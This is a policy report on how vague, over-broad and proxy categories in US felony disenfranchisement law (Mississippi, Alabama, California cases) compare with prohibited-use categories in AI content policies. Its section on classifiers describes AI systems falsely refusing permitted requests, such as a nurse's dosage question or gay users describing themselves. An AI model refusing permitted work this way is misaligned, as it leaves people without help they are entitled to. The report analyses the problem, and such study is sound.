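# Vague and proxy categories in US felony disenfranchisement, and what they suggest for prohibited-use categories in AI content policies

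## Losing the vote for a crime, and being refused by an AI system

Felony disenfranchisement is the loss of the right to vote because of a criminal conviction. All but two US states practise it in some form. Several have at some time described the disqualifying crimes in terms that leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, such as "infamous" crimes or crimes "involving moral turpitude". The latter is an old legal phrase for conduct thought base or depraved, and there is no settled list of the crimes it covers. Companies that offer AI systems write similar bans. They forbid broad kinds of use, such as surveillance or hateful content, and software applies the ban to each request. In both cases, the official or program that applies the description usually did not help write it.

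### Who loses the vote

A felony is a serious crime, in most states one punishable by more than a year in prison. A misdemeanour is a lesser crime, usually punished by a fine or a short stay in a local jail. Most disenfranchisement laws apply only to felonies, but the Brennan Center's *Criminal Disenfranchisement Laws Across the United States* (2026) notes that states differ on whether, and in what circumstances, someone can lose the vote for a misdemeanour.

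Whether people keep the vote after a conviction, and whether they can get it back, "depends on state law", according to the Justice Department's *Guide to State Voting Rules That Apply After a Criminal Conviction*. *Some voters with felony convictions face new rules for the midterms* (Watford, 2026) describes the rules in late October 2026. Twenty-three states restored the vote on release from prison, and 15 required people to meet further conditions first, typically finishing probation or parole (supervision outside prison). In 10 states, people convicted of some felonies could lose the vote indefinitely or have to take extra steps to regain it. Maine, Vermont and the District of Columbia let people vote while in prison.

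States within each of these groups also set different conditions. Arizona restores the vote automatically after someone completes the sentence for a first felony, but after a second felony only a pardon or a judge can restore it. Tennessee requires proof that an applicant has kept up with child support for the past twelve months. Someone convicted of burglary in Ohio can lose the vote only while in prison, whereas someone convicted of the same crime in Texas can also be barred from voting during years of parole.

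The most recent national estimate, in *Locked Out 2024* (Uggen, Larson and colleagues, 2024), is that 4,049,978 people, about 1.7% of adult citizens, were barred from voting as of the November 2024 election. The report was written for the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against these laws. The rate was 4.5% among Black adult citizens and 1.3% among everyone else. The report gives 1.55% for Latino citizens but treats this as a minimum, because prison and probation records often omit ethnicity. Among states that disenfranchise anyone, the rate ranged from 0.14% in Massachusetts to 7.7% in Tennessee, where 16% of Black adult citizens could not vote.

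Fewer than three in ten of the four million people barred from voting were in prison or jail. About 40% had finished their sentences, and the rest were on probation or parole. Robert Lilly, who was on parole in Texas, told the researchers that he would be 81 before he could vote.

These figures are modeled estimates, and the least certain is the count of people who have finished their sentences, about 1.6 million. Uggen and colleagues calculated it by taking each year's prison releases and new probation cases since 1948 and subtracting the people they expected to have died or returned to the criminal justice system. Different assumptions about reoffending would change the total. They report a fall of 31% since 2016, which they attribute mainly to changes in the law and smaller prison, probation and parole populations, and partly to their own revised methods. The estimate also predates the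 November 2026 vote that ended the lifetime ban in Virginia, which had about 264,000 of the people counted.

The count is designed to exclude eligible voters who do not vote because they misunderstand the rules or fear prosecution. The fear has some basis. In August 2022 Florida's governor announced the arrest of 20 people for voting or registering while ineligible, and police video showed that some of them were surprised and confused. This group could be large when a rule is unclearly worded, since someone unsure whether an old conviction counts may decide not to vote.

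### Richardson v. Ramirez

The constitutional basis for felony disenfranchisement is a 1974 Supreme Court decision. The case began between February and April 1972, when three Californians who had long since served their sentences tried to register to vote. Ramirez had a 1952 robbery conviction in Texas, for which he had spent three months in jail. Lee had a 1955 conviction for possessing heroin, and Gill had convictions for burglary and forgery. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, two county clerks and a county registrar of voters turned them away. From here on, "registrar" means any local official who decides whether a person may go on the voter roll.

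California's constitution at the time barred anyone convicted of an "infamous crime" from voting. The registration form required applicants to swear whether they had been convicted of a felony "which disqualifies" them from voting, so they had to decide whether their conviction was disqualifying before any official did. The registrar then accepted or refused the application, and anyone refused could ask a court to review the decision. Registrars also had to remove voters who were later convicted of a disqualifying crime.

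The three men argued that their exclusion violated the equal protection guarantee in Section 1 of the Fourteenth Amendment. Courts ordinarily review limits on voting strictly. According to Human Rights Watch, a state must show that the restriction is necessary to a legitimate and substantial interest and is the least restrictive way of serving it. The California Supreme Court agreed with the men, but the US Supreme Court reversed its judgment by six votes to three.

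Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion relied on Section 2 of the same amendment. That section, written just after the Civil War, reduces a state's representation in Congress in proportion to the adult male citizens it keeps from voting, "except for participation in rebellion, or other crime". Rehnquist read the exception as permission, reasoning that drafters who expressly spared states any penalty for excluding people because of crime could hardly have meant the general words of Section 1 to forbid it. He also noted that 29 state constitutions already contained or authorised such exclusions, and that Congress had accepted them when it readmitted the former Confederate states to the Union. The majority left legislatures to decide whether it was wise to go on excluding people who had served their time.

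Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that exempting one kind of exclusion from Section 2's penalty did not amount to approving it. He saw Section 2 as a special remedy. Congress could not yet pass an outright grant of the vote to Black men, so it gave the Southern states a choice between enfranchising them and losing House seats. His argument is logically hard to answer, since an exemption from one penalty is not usually an exemption from every other rule. The majority relied largely on history in its answer, and its ruling is still the law.

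So a state may take the vote away for a felony without passing the severe test. But the Court did not decide the men's other complaint, that registrars in different counties read the words "infamous crime" differently, and sent it back to California. The case also concerned felonies. In a 1995 Mississippi case that Human Rights Watch cites, a federal trial court applied the severe test because the conviction was for a misdemeanour.

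### Usage policies, classifiers and refusals

A usage policy is an AI company's published rules on what people may not do with its models. The policy groups banned uses into prohibited-use categories. Staff write it in ordinary prose, much as a legislature drafts a statute, but people rarely check individual requests against it. Software does most of the checking, in two main ways.

Developers train the model itself by showing it many examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. The second mechanism is a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a request or an answer is to fall in a prohibited category. The company picks a threshold, and the system blocks exchanges that score above it or passes them on for review.

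Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold for blocking a question is 0.8. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal, and the system blocks the question because it scores 0.83. Someone who intends harm phrases the question more carefully and gets an answer because it scores 0.6. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5, it will stop the second person but also block many more nurses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and an engineer can't determine from the policy's wording where to set it.

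A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what someone asked. The model may refuse openly, by saying it cannot help, or evasively, by giving a few safe generalities instead of the answer. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the policy, properly read, allows. Counting false refusals therefore requires first deciding what the policy allows, and where the policy is unclear, two careful people may sort the same refusals differently.

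### Vague, over-broad and proxy categories

People who object to a ban in either field often call it "vague" when they mean something else. They use the word for three separate faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

A rule is vague when its words do not settle whether ordinary cases fall under it. "Crime involving moral turpitude" is the standard legal example. Neither a registrar nor a person convicted of drunk driving, or of possessing a small amount of a drug, can tell from the phrase whether it covers the conviction. An AI policy that forbids "harmful content" without defining it has the same defect. If a novelist asks for a convincing scene of a character planning a suicide, the policy does not make clear whether the request is prohibited.

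A rule can be perfectly clear and still be over-broad, meaning that it covers much that it was not meant to stop. *Virginia Topples Its Jim Crow-Era Lifetime Ban on Voting* (Burness, 2026) explains that the constitutions of Iowa and Kentucky, and until November 2026 that of Virginia, impose a lifetime loss of the vote for any felony unless the governor intervenes. (Governors' orders now soften the rule in Iowa and Kentucky.) Maryland reserves its permanent ban for people who have bought or sold votes. The meaning of "any felony" is clear to a registrar, but whether the wider rule is too wide depends on its aim. If the aim is to protect elections from cheats, the rule covers many people who never cheated in one. A legislator who thinks that every felony shows unfitness to vote would say that it fits exactly. In an AI policy, a ban on all discussion of explosives would be just as clear, and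 it would shut out quarry engineers and mining historians as well as bomb-makers.

A proxy is a precise item that stands in for a group of people. If drafters believe that one group is convicted of petty theft more often than others, and for that reason make petty theft disqualifying while leaving graver crimes off the list, petty theft is a proxy offence. The wording is clear and may not cover many people. The fault lies in the reason for including petty theft, which a reader would not find by studying the text alone. In an AI system, a filter for hateful content might block every message containing the word "queer". A computer can apply that rule without any judgement, but the rule will stop gay people describing themselves as well as some abuse.

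These last two examples differ in purpose. The drafters chose petty theft because of whom it would exclude. This is discriminatory purpose, which means adopting a rule because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. The filter's designers chose the word to catch abuse, but it also happened to track a group. This is disparate impact, which means a rule affects one group more heavily, whatever its purpose. Under American constitutional law, a heavier effect on one race does not by itself violate equal protection, as Human Rights Watch points out; a challenger must also prove intent.

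A category can have one of these faults or several at once. Alabama's constitution once took the vote from people guilty of misdemeanours "of moral turpitude". In Hunter v. Underwood (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that provision because it was intended to keep Black citizens from voting and still disqualified them at a higher rate. The provision was both vague and a proxy for race, and a precise definition would have fixed only the vagueness. A closed list, which names every disqualifying item, removes most of the doubt about what counts, but every item on it could still be a proxy.

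Lawyers and historians wrote most of the work on disenfranchisement, and computer scientists wrote much of the work on how AI companies enforce their bans. The two literatures are separate, and this report draws on both to make the comparison. Its value depends largely on what caused the harm in the voting cases. If hostile drafters and registrars caused it, and would have done so under any wording, a company with no such aim can learn little from the history. If loose wording applied by many separate decision-makers was enough to produce uneven and lopsided results, even where nobody intended them, the same could happen with a classifier.

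## Minor offences chosen to stand in for race

In Mississippi and Alabama, the drafters were openly hostile to Black voters. But the Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny the vote because of race, so a constitution that named Black citizens would have invited a federal challenge. The drafters instead listed disqualifying crimes that applied to everyone, and chose those crimes according to whom they expected the courts to convict.

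### Mississippi's list of 1890

Mississippi's 1869 constitution gave the vote to adult male residents "who are not disqualified by reason of any crime" and did not list the crimes. The 1890 convention replaced those words with section 241, which barred from voting anyone convicted of bribery, burglary, theft, arson, obtaining money or goods under false pretences, perjury, forgery, embezzlement or bigamy.

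Section 241 left out murder, rape and robbery, which the old wording had been wide enough to cover. Because the section was a closed list, a conviction for any of these crimes did not take away the right to vote. A man who had committed murder could vote after leaving prison, but a man who had stolen chickens could not. In *Harness v. Watson* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, described the change as removing supposed "white crimes" and adding supposed "black crimes". Strictly, the drafters had no earlier list to remove crimes from, and they dropped the violent crimes by naming others instead.

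Some of the nine offences had an older and more respectable history. The historian Holloway (2025) notes in *Expert Report of Dr. Philippa (Pippa) Holloway* that Mississippi allowed disenfranchisement for bribery, perjury and forgery before the Civil War, when almost no Black resident could have voted. Most of the nine also involve dishonesty, so a reader who knew nothing of the convention could take section 241 for an attempt to stop dishonest people from voting, although arson does not fit that reading well.

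The delegates stated their racial purpose openly. The convention's president, Solomon Calhoon, declared: "We came here to exclude the Negro." McDuff, Moore and colleagues quote this and several similar speeches in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written on behalf of two Black men who lost the vote under section 241. They were arguing for one side, but the judges who ruled against their clients accepted the same account of the 1890 convention.

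The most detailed explanation came six years later from the state's supreme court, in *Ratliff v. Beale*. W. T. Ratliff, the sheriff and tax collector of Hinds County, had seized a piece of tax-exempt furniture from Ambus Beale to make him pay his poll tax. Men had to pay this tax, two dollars a year, before they could vote. Whether Ratliff could sell the furniture depended on an ambiguous phrase in the constitution, which Chief Justice Cooper interpreted by asking what the tax was for. Forced collection made sense if the convention had wanted money for schools, but it would defeat the aim if the convention had wanted fewer voters, since everyone compelled to pay would then have met the condition for voting. Cooper concluded that the tax was mainly "a clog upon the franchise", so Ratliff could not sell the furniture.

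Cooper went through the other voting provisions, including the list of crimes, to establish that purpose. He wrote that the convention "swept the circle of expedients" to obstruct Black voting as far as federal law allowed. He thought Black criminals were inclined to "furtive offenses" and white ones to "robust crimes". Because the convention could not discriminate against the race, he wrote, it "discriminated against its characteristics" and against the offences he attributed to its weaker members. Burglary, theft, arson and false pretences therefore disqualified a voter, while robbery and murder did not.

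Cooper's opinion is unusually good evidence of the convention's purpose. He had no wish to condemn the convention and plainly shared its view of Black Mississippians. Nobody had asked him to rule on the list of crimes, so he had no reason to slant his description of it. The opinion is evidence of what the drafters believed, but it is no evidence that Black people actually stole more often.

Being this open carried little legal risk at the time. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the state's voting provisions did not discriminate "on their face" and that the challenger had shown only "that evil was possible under them".

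McDuff and colleagues report that Black citizens made up 66.9% of Mississippi's registered voters in 1867 and 5.7% in 1892. The list of crimes can explain only part of that drop, because the same constitution also imposed a poll tax and a literacy test and required every voter to register again. Voters removed burglary from section 241 in 1950 and added murder and rape in 1968. Federal courts later treated these changes as removing the provision's discriminatory taint.

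### How larceny laws supplied the convictions

A list of disqualifying crimes excludes only people whom courts convict of them. Southern legislatures had done much of the groundwork for those convictions before 1890. Holloway, who wrote her report for the plaintiff in a Tennessee voting case, finds that nearly every southern state lowered the threshold for felony larceny between 1874 and 1882, which turned thefts that had been misdemeanours into felonies.

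Mississippi's version, passed in 1876, became known as the Pig Law. It lowered the threshold for grand larceny from $25 to $10 and made the theft of certain livestock grand larceny whatever the animal's value. People convicted of grand larceny already lost the vote. Governor Adelbert Ames, a Republican, vetoed the bill when it first passed, pointing out that stealing an animal worth a dollar or two could lead to the penitentiary. "Even if sent for a short time," he wrote, "the person so sentenced is disfranchised." The bill still became law that year.

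Ames's message proves that legislators knew how the law would affect voters, but knowledge alone does not amount to discriminatory purpose. Holloway goes further and calls disenfranchisement an important intent of the law, on the grounds that grand larceny already disqualified people from voting in Mississippi. She quotes Ames's message in support.

Until 1875, Tennessee treated the theft of anything worth more than $10 as grand larceny. The legislature then raised the threshold to $30 and sent people convicted of smaller thefts to county jails and workhouses, but it repealed the change in 1877. The state penitentiary held 519 people for larceny in 1874, 279 in 1876, 407 in 1878 and 580 in 1888. The timing fits the changes in the law, but four counts are too few to rule out other causes, such as a growing population or harsher policing. The counts also aren't broken down by race. For all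 crimes together, Black people made up 52% of Tennessee's state prisoners in 1866 and about three-quarters in 1891.

Other states achieved the same result in different ways. Virginia amended its constitution in 1876 to disenfranchise people convicted of minor property crimes. Elsewhere, courts and attorneys general decided that an existing disqualification for "larceny" included petty larceny. Legislatures could exclude more people by broadening the definition of a crime, and courts could do so by interpreting the term more broadly, without changing the voting rule.

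The Page 99 Test's *Pippa Holloway's Living in Infamy* (2013), a short piece on Holloway's history of these laws, quotes a remark that shows the tone of the campaign. The speaker thought it was an insult to rightful voters to make them go to the polls with "chicken-thieves and sheep-stealers".

Holloway stresses that Black southerners did not commit larceny at higher rates than white southerners. Bias at every stage, from arrest to verdict, led to more convictions. The voting rule depends on convictions, so larceny could work as a proxy for race even if the drafters were wrong to believe that theft was a Black crime. Police and juries who shared that belief could produce the convictions that seemed to confirm it.

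Cornelius "Canary" Curtis, a Black man in Knoxville, Tennessee, was one of the people this system disenfranchised. Legal History Blog's *Holloway on Race and Partisanship in Criminal Disenfranchisement Laws* (2012) records that he lost the vote for a larceny conviction in 1907. Seven years later he was still petitioning to regain his rights.

### Alabama's section 182

Alabama held its own convention in 1901. Its president, John B. Knox, opened by saying that the delegates aimed "to establish white supremacy in this State" within the limits of the federal constitution, and that they must do it "by law--not by force or fraud".

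The state's 1875 constitution already disqualified people from voting for treason, embezzlement of public funds, malfeasance in office, larceny, bribery and any other crime punishable by imprisonment in the penitentiary. Nearly all of these were felonies. Section 182 of the new constitution kept the general rule about penitentiary crimes and added many lesser offences. The offences it named included receiving stolen property, assault and battery on a wife, bigamy, living in adultery and marriage or sex between races (which the text called "miscegenation"). It also disqualified anyone convicted "as a vagrant or tramp" or of "any infamous crime or crime involving moral turpitude", a catch-all whose reach registrars had to work out case by case.

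Alabama's method therefore differed from Mississippi's. Its section disqualified people for murder and robbery, which it named, and for all other penitentiary crimes. Alabama was selective only among lesser offences, where the omissions are strange. A person lost the vote for petty larceny or passing a bad cheque, but not for assaulting a police officer, mailing pornography, helping someone convicted of a misdemeanour to escape, or second-degree manslaughter that was not a felony.

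The convention left little record of its debates on section 182, but historians have traced the source of the section's list of crimes. According to the federal appeals decision *Underwood v. Hunter* (Vance, 1984), the committee on voting worked from a draft by John Fielding Burns, a planter from the Black Belt, the state's old plantation region. Burns was also a justice of the peace, and he listed the crimes he had seen over the years in his court, where nearly all the cases involved Black people. He would also have barred "bastards or loafers" and people with contagious diseases from voting. Newspapers reported his estimate that wife-beating alone would disqualify sixty percent of Black men.

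That number was a boast and has no value as a crime statistic. Burns's way of compiling the list is more revealing, because he saw in court the people whom constables and landowners chose to bring before him, not a fair sample of wrongdoing in the district. Burns evidently did bear ill will, but a list copied from his caseload would have carried those choices into the constitution even if he had not.

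### Hunter v. Underwood

Section 182 lasted more than eighty years before a challenge to its origins succeeded. In 1977 the Montgomery County registrars refused to put Carmen Edwards, who was Black, on the voter roll, and in 1978 the Jefferson County registrars did the same to Victor Underwood, who was white. Each had a conviction for presenting a worthless cheque, a misdemeanour. Section 182 did not name that offence, but the registrars followed opinions of the state's attorney general and treated it as a crime of moral turpitude.

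Edwards and Underwood sued all 67 county boards of registrars on behalf of everyone in Alabama who had lost the vote solely because of a misdemeanour. They argued that the convention had chosen the minor offences to exclude Black voters, and that the choice had worked.

The trial court ruled against them in 1981. It accepted that keeping Black citizens from voting had been a major purpose of the convention, but it found no proof that racism had motivated the section on crimes in particular. It also held that a legitimate reason for the section would make it valid anyway. The appeals court reversed in 1984, in an opinion by Vance, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in April 1985. Rehnquist, who had also written *Richardson v. Ramirez*, wrote the opinion for all eight justices who took part.

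Both courts used a two-step test that the Supreme Court had set out in a 1977 zoning case. The challengers must first show that racial discrimination was more likely than not a substantial or motivating factor in adopting the rule, though it need not have been the only motive or even the main one. If they succeed, the state must show that it would have adopted the same rule without that factor.

Edwards and Underwood's evidence for the first step was Knox's speech, Burns's list and the agreement of expert witnesses on both sides that section 182 had to be read together with the convention's other voting rules. Their evidence also included an estimate by the registrars' own expert that section 182 had excluded about ten times as many Black people as white people by January 1903. Vance found that, in the modern period, Black residents of Jefferson and Montgomery counties were, "by even the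 most modest estimates", at least 1.7 times as likely as white residents to lose the vote for a minor offence.

Those two numbers measure different things, so they don't show a fall from ten to 1.7. The earlier figure, ten, compares how many people of each race the whole section excluded across the state. The later figure, 1.7, compares the chance that a resident of each race would be excluded, in two counties and only for offences that did not carry a penitentiary sentence. Both show a racial disparity in the same direction, and the state did not contest the section's racial effect before the Supreme Court.

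At the second step, Alabama argued that a state may keep lawbreakers from voting. Vance reasoned that a convention with that aim would have included all minor crimes, whereas this one left out assaults on the police. He acknowledged that an incomplete list does not prove a bad motive, because legislatures often deal with one part of a problem at a time. But once other evidence has shown a bad motive, an incomplete list counts against an innocent explanation. He found no evidence that the convention had an innocent purpose.

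The state also argued that the convention had aimed at poor white voters as well as Black voters. Historical evidence supports this. In the 1890s the Populists, a party with strong support among poor farmers, had threatened the Democrats' hold on the South, and both parties had competed for Black votes. Vance cited modern scholars who held that the organisers wanted to exclude dissident poor whites, and The Page 99 Test describes southern states widening their laws in these years to take in lower-class white men. The state's expert conceded that when the delegates spoke of excluding "the corrupt and the ignorant", they meant Black people and lower-class whites.

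The defence that section 182 was also meant to exclude poor whites failed because it admitted the racial purpose. Rehnquist held that a wish to exclude poor whites did not offset the wish to exclude Black voters, and that Alabama would not have adopted the section without the racial motive. Experts on both sides testified that the convention's leaders used the section's obvious racial aim to win over delegates who represented poor white areas. In return, those delegates supported measures such as the poll tax, which kept their own voters from the polls.

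Alabama also relied on Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, the basis for the decision in *Richardson*. Rehnquist held that its exception for "other crime" did not permit purposeful racial discrimination. His ruling covered only offences not punishable by imprisonment in the penitentiary and left the disqualification for felonies in place.

Vance credited the modern registrars with applying section 182 in good faith and without regard to race. Their good faith did not save the section, because applying a biased list impartially still produces a biased roll. Hostility motivated the drafters of section 182, but later officials only had to follow its text and the attorney general's opinions to keep its effect going for eight decades.

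### The arithmetic of a proxy

Underwood was white, but he lost his vote under a rule aimed mainly at Black citizens. An invented example shows why such rules always exclude some people outside the target group, and how a drafter can set the racial balance of an exclusion without mentioning race.

In a hypothetical state, groups A and B each have 10,000 adults. Courts convict 6% of group A and 2% of group B of petty theft, and 2% of group A and 4% of group B of serious assault. For simplicity, nobody has both convictions. The drafter controls only which offences disqualify people from voting.

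| Disqualifying offence | Excluded from A | Excluded from B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft only | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| Serious assault only | 200 | 400 | 0.5 |
| Both | 800 | 600 | 1.33 |

The people and their convictions are the same in every row, and only the list of disqualifying offences changes. If the list contains only theft, a member of A is three times as likely as a member of B to lose the vote. If it contains only assault, a member of A is half as likely as a member of B to lose it. A drafter hostile to A would choose the first row, and the text would still apply equally to everyone convicted of theft.

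If *a* and *b* are the two groups' conviction rates for one offence, the ratio for a whole list is the sum of the *a*'s divided by the sum of the *b*'s. This equals the average of the separate ratios *a*/*b*, weighted by *b*. In the table, theft has a ratio of 3 and a weight of one-third, and assault has a ratio of 0.5 and a weight of two-thirds, which gives 1.33. Adding an offence moves the overall ratio towards that offence's own ratio. Given what the Mississippi drafters believed about who committed which crimes, adding murder and robbery would have reduced the racial disparity section 241 produced, so they had as much reason to leave those crimes out as to put theft in.

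The drafter cannot avoid disenfranchising the 200 members of B in the first row without finding an offence of which courts never convict anyone in group B, or naming the group outright. A drafter who also dislikes the poorer members of B may not mind if they lose the vote. The proxy is also poor at its main task of disenfranchising A, since 9,400 members of A keep the vote. That is one reason both conventions combined their lists of crimes with poll taxes and literacy tests.

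The conviction rates in the table could arise even if A's members steal no more than B's. If 10% of each group steals, and courts convict 60% of the thieves in A but only 20% of those in B, the conviction rates are still 6% and 2%. If Holloway is right about southern policing, unequal conviction of this kind is closer to what happened than any real difference in conduct.

Any such ratio also depends on what the list is compared with, and the judges in *Harness v. Watson* (2022) disagreed about the right comparison. Judge James Ho compared Mississippi's list with a ban covering all felonies, which the Supreme Court allows. By that measure the list now has no racial effect of its own, and the challengers conceded that it excludes no greater share of Black Mississippians than a ban for all felonies would. Judge James Graves, dissenting, compared Black and white adults in the state and found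 that Black adults were 2.7 times as likely to lose the vote under section 241.

These findings are compatible. Ho measured what the choice of crimes adds to the disparity, and Graves measured the whole disparity, including any part that comes from arrests and trials. Ho also pointed out that, under the challengers' theory, Mississippi could escape the charge of discrimination by disqualifying people for every felony, which would exclude more Black citizens than before. Likewise, in the invented example, disqualifying people for both offences instead of theft alone lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.33 but raises the number of people excluded in group A from 600 to 800.

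Ho described any racism in policing or the courts as "upstream" of section 241, and so a separate wrong. That is at least arguable for Mississippi today, but it is much harder to defend for the 1870s, when the legislature made stealing a pig a felony after the governor had warned in writing that the thief would lose the vote.

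## An undefined standard applied county by county

Alabama's constitution barred people convicted of crimes "involving moral turpitude" from voting, and California's had done the same for "infamous" crimes since 1849. Neither constitution defined these terms, so local officials had to decide which convictions they covered. Officials in different counties reached different answers, so whether someone could vote depended partly on where they lived.

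### The phrase and the courts' test

Judges and officials also used "moral turpitude" outside voting law, to decide which convictions could discredit a witness, which lawyers to discipline and which immigrants to deport. Alabama's supreme court had tied the term to voting by 1884, in a passage that the California judge Stanley Mosk quotes in *Otsuka v. Hite* (1966). The Alabama judges presumed that anyone convicted of a felony, or of another "base offense indicative of great moral turpitude", was unfit to vote. They said the purpose of excluding them was to preserve "the purity of the ballot box".

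The delegates of 1901 may have chosen the phrase because it was familiar or because it was vague. The legal scholar Julia Simon-Kerr took the second view in a 2012 article, *Moral Turpitude*, arguing that voting officials used the vagueness to act on the delegates' racial aims without having to write down their reasons. McGuire, Lang and colleagues quote her in *Opposition to Motion to Dismiss and Brief in Support* (2017), written on behalf of the people challenging Alabama's rule in *Thompson v. Alabama*, a federal case that began in 2016. The state replied that the phrase was a common legal standard. It was common in other fields, but by 1996 only two other states, Alaska and Georgia, had it in their constitutions as a ground for disenfranchisement.

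Alabama's courts did develop a test, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Alabama Advisory Opinions August 10, 1979* (1979) sets out. In one definition, moral turpitude is "anything done contrary to justice, honesty, principle, or good morals". The courts added that the act must be wrong in itself (*malum in se*), not merely because a statute forbids it (*malum prohibitum*). They also treated any crime that requires an intent to defraud as involving moral turpitude.

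The test works for easy cases. Forgery counts because cheating someone would be wrong even if no statute forbade it, while doing business without a licence does not, because the only wrong is ignoring the licensing law. But the test does not settle drug possession, which some people think is wrong in itself and others think is wrong only because it is illegal. A registrar can decide such a case only by using personal moral judgment. Alabama's attorney general made a similar admission before *Hunter v. Underwood* reached the Supreme Court, writing that the classification of new offences "will turn upon the moral standards of the judges who decide the question".

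### California narrows the words without listing the crimes

In 1850 California's legislature defined a crime as infamous if the punishment was death or state prison, but it left that definition out of its new code in 1872. Officials kept treating most felonies as infamous until 1966, when the state's supreme court decided *Otsuka v. Hite*.

Katsuki James Otsuka, a Quaker, refused to report for military service in the Second World War and served a three-year sentence. His fellow plaintiff, Abbott, walked out of a civilian work camp because he had come to see its work as part of the war effort. More than twenty years later, the Los Angeles County registrar refused to register either man to vote.

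Mosk, writing for a four-to-three majority, found that the only tenable purpose of the exclusion was to keep corrupt people from tainting elections, for instance by selling their votes. A ban on everyone with a felony conviction did not fit that purpose. Conspiring to commit a misdemeanour was a felony in California, so under such a ban two people who plotted to drive a car without a muffler would lose the vote. To save the provision, Mosk limited it to crimes of "moral corruption and dishonesty" whose elements marked the offender as a threat to the integrity of elections. Refusing to fight on grounds of conscience was not such a crime, so the two men won.

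Mosk did not say which crimes met the standard. In dissent, Justice Louis Burke asked by "what standard" the registrar of voters was to determine who posed such a threat. He asked whether murder would qualify, and whether it would matter that the offender had been drunk or had since led an exemplary life. Mosk answered a similar worry in a footnote. He saw "no real danger" that the decision would burden registrars with discretion, because judges would ultimately decide the question and anyone refused could go to court.

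Mosk's opinion contained language to support two different tests, and Burke's example of murder shows how they could lead to opposite results. A clerk who asked whether murder shows moral corruption would turn a murderer away, but one who asked whether murderers are likely to corrupt elections could well register the same person.

When Duncan James, the district attorney of Mendocino County, argued *Richardson v. Ramirez* before the U.S. Supreme Court in January 1974, he described how he coped with the ruling. According to the transcript, an applicant who admitted a felony conviction filled in a second form with the offence, the date and the place. The clerk forwarded it to James, who sent for a certified copy of the conviction and decided whether the crime was infamous. He handled perhaps 12 to 18 such cases a year in a county of about 60,000 people, and estimated that a quarter of them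 involved crimes not on his list.

James, a conscientious official, had assembled the list himself. He took some crimes, such as forgery and bribery, from another clause of the state constitution. For burglary he relied on a footnote in *Otsuka*, which also named murder, manslaughter, mayhem, rape, arson, robbery and larceny. But Mosk had written that footnote to explain what "felony" meant in traditional English law, not to say who should lose the vote. When David Richardson challenged James's refusal, the local court agreed that second-degree burglary was infamous.

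### The survey of the counties

In 1972 California's secretary of state asked county election officials how they were applying *Otsuka*, and 49 of the 58 counties replied. Most had tried to develop consistent criteria. A few had put their policies in writing, but the majority decided case by case. The secretary of state's report, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, concluded that a person convicted of "almost any given felony" would be eligible to vote in some counties and ineligible in others. It called for guidelines from the legislature or the courts.

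One of the justices read out examples at the argument. Murder disqualified an applicant in at least four counties but did not in at least six others, and selling drugs did so in at least five but did not in at least nine others. These counts cover only ten counties for murder and fourteen for drug sales, so they show that counties disagreed but not how most of the state behaved. Nobody defended the pattern. George Roth, who argued for the state, conceded that 58 counties had produced "58 different interpretations". That was an exaggeration, since nine counties had not answered, but he also accepted that all three men in the case could have voted somewhere in California.

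A further problem was that the clerks had gone back to simpler rules that they could apply from a form. *Ramirez v. Brown* (Mosk, 1973) records why the three men were refused. The San Luis Obispo clerk refused Ramirez because he had a felony conviction and had been incarcerated. The Monterey clerk refused Lee because he had a felony conviction and no pardon from the governor. In Stanislaus County, Gill's prior felony convictions were enough. As stated, none of these reasons addressed whether the man's crime made him a threat to elections, the only question *Otsuka* allowed.

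California's record matters because it lacks the open racial purpose found in Alabama and Mississippi. Both sides in *Ramirez* attributed the lack of uniformity to differing readings of *Otsuka*. The clerks do not appear to have been eager to exclude people. In a separate survey that Justice Marshall cited, officials in 52 of the 58 counties, which had more than 97% of the state's registered voters, agreed that people who had finished their sentences should not be barred from voting. Loose wording and separate decision-makers were enough to produce uneven results. The county totals for each crime cannot show whether those results also fell more heavily on one race.

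The unevenness was one reason for the lawsuit. Joshua Douglas, a law professor who interviewed the men's lawyer, Marty Glick, writes that Glick's organisation thought it fundamentally unfair for eligibility to vary by county. It sought plaintiffs from different parts of the state.

No court ever ruled on the claim of a "total lack of uniformity" that the US Supreme Court sent back to California in June 1974. California's secretary of state had told the justices that the variation was "utterly indefensible", whatever they thought of a uniform ban. In November, voters amended the state constitution so that only people in prison or on parole for a felony would lose the vote. Three weeks later, Mosk (1974), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Ramirez v. Brown*, dismissed the claim as moot. The new rule left clerks nothing to interpret, so the amendment gave the men what they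 wanted without establishing that the old system had been unlawful.

### Alabama's competing lists

In June 1979 Jenny Knight, a member of the Board of Registrars in Morgan County, Alabama, wrote to the state attorney general that it had "always been difficult and confusing" to tell which crimes involved moral turpitude, and asked for "some form of a list". She also asked about worthless cheques, the offence for which registrars had turned away Edwards and Underwood.

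The Alabama Attorney General replied that the question could not be settled conclusively, because the courts had decided it one case at a time, often in cases that had nothing to do with voting. His office listed fourteen offences that courts had held to involve moral turpitude, including murder, burglary, forgery, larceny of any amount, income tax evasion, selling marijuana, deserting the armed forces in wartime and obtaining money by a worthless cheque. It also listed twelve that courts had held did not, including assault and battery, distilling, trespass, drink-driving, speeding and helping a prisoner to escape. The office warned that the list might not be complete. Knight could use it to classify the offences it named, but not any others.

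After *Hunter v. Underwood*, the legislature revived the phrase in a 1996 constitutional amendment, which disqualified people convicted of "a felony involving moral turpitude". The phrase had previously added misdemeanours to a rule that already disqualified people for any felony. Now it limited which felonies were disqualifying, so people convicted of other felonies could vote.

This made the text more generous but left registrars with harder decisions. A list that cleared speeding and public drunkenness was little help in sorting hundreds of felonies. In March 2005 another attorney general issued an opinion that repeated the old definition of "baseness, vileness or depravity" and named some broad kinds of crime. Two years later the state's court administration office compiled a list of 70 felonies. The Marshall Project's *Which Sinners Get to Vote in Alabama?* reports that the two lists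 did not match and that it remained unclear whether drug possession was disqualifying.

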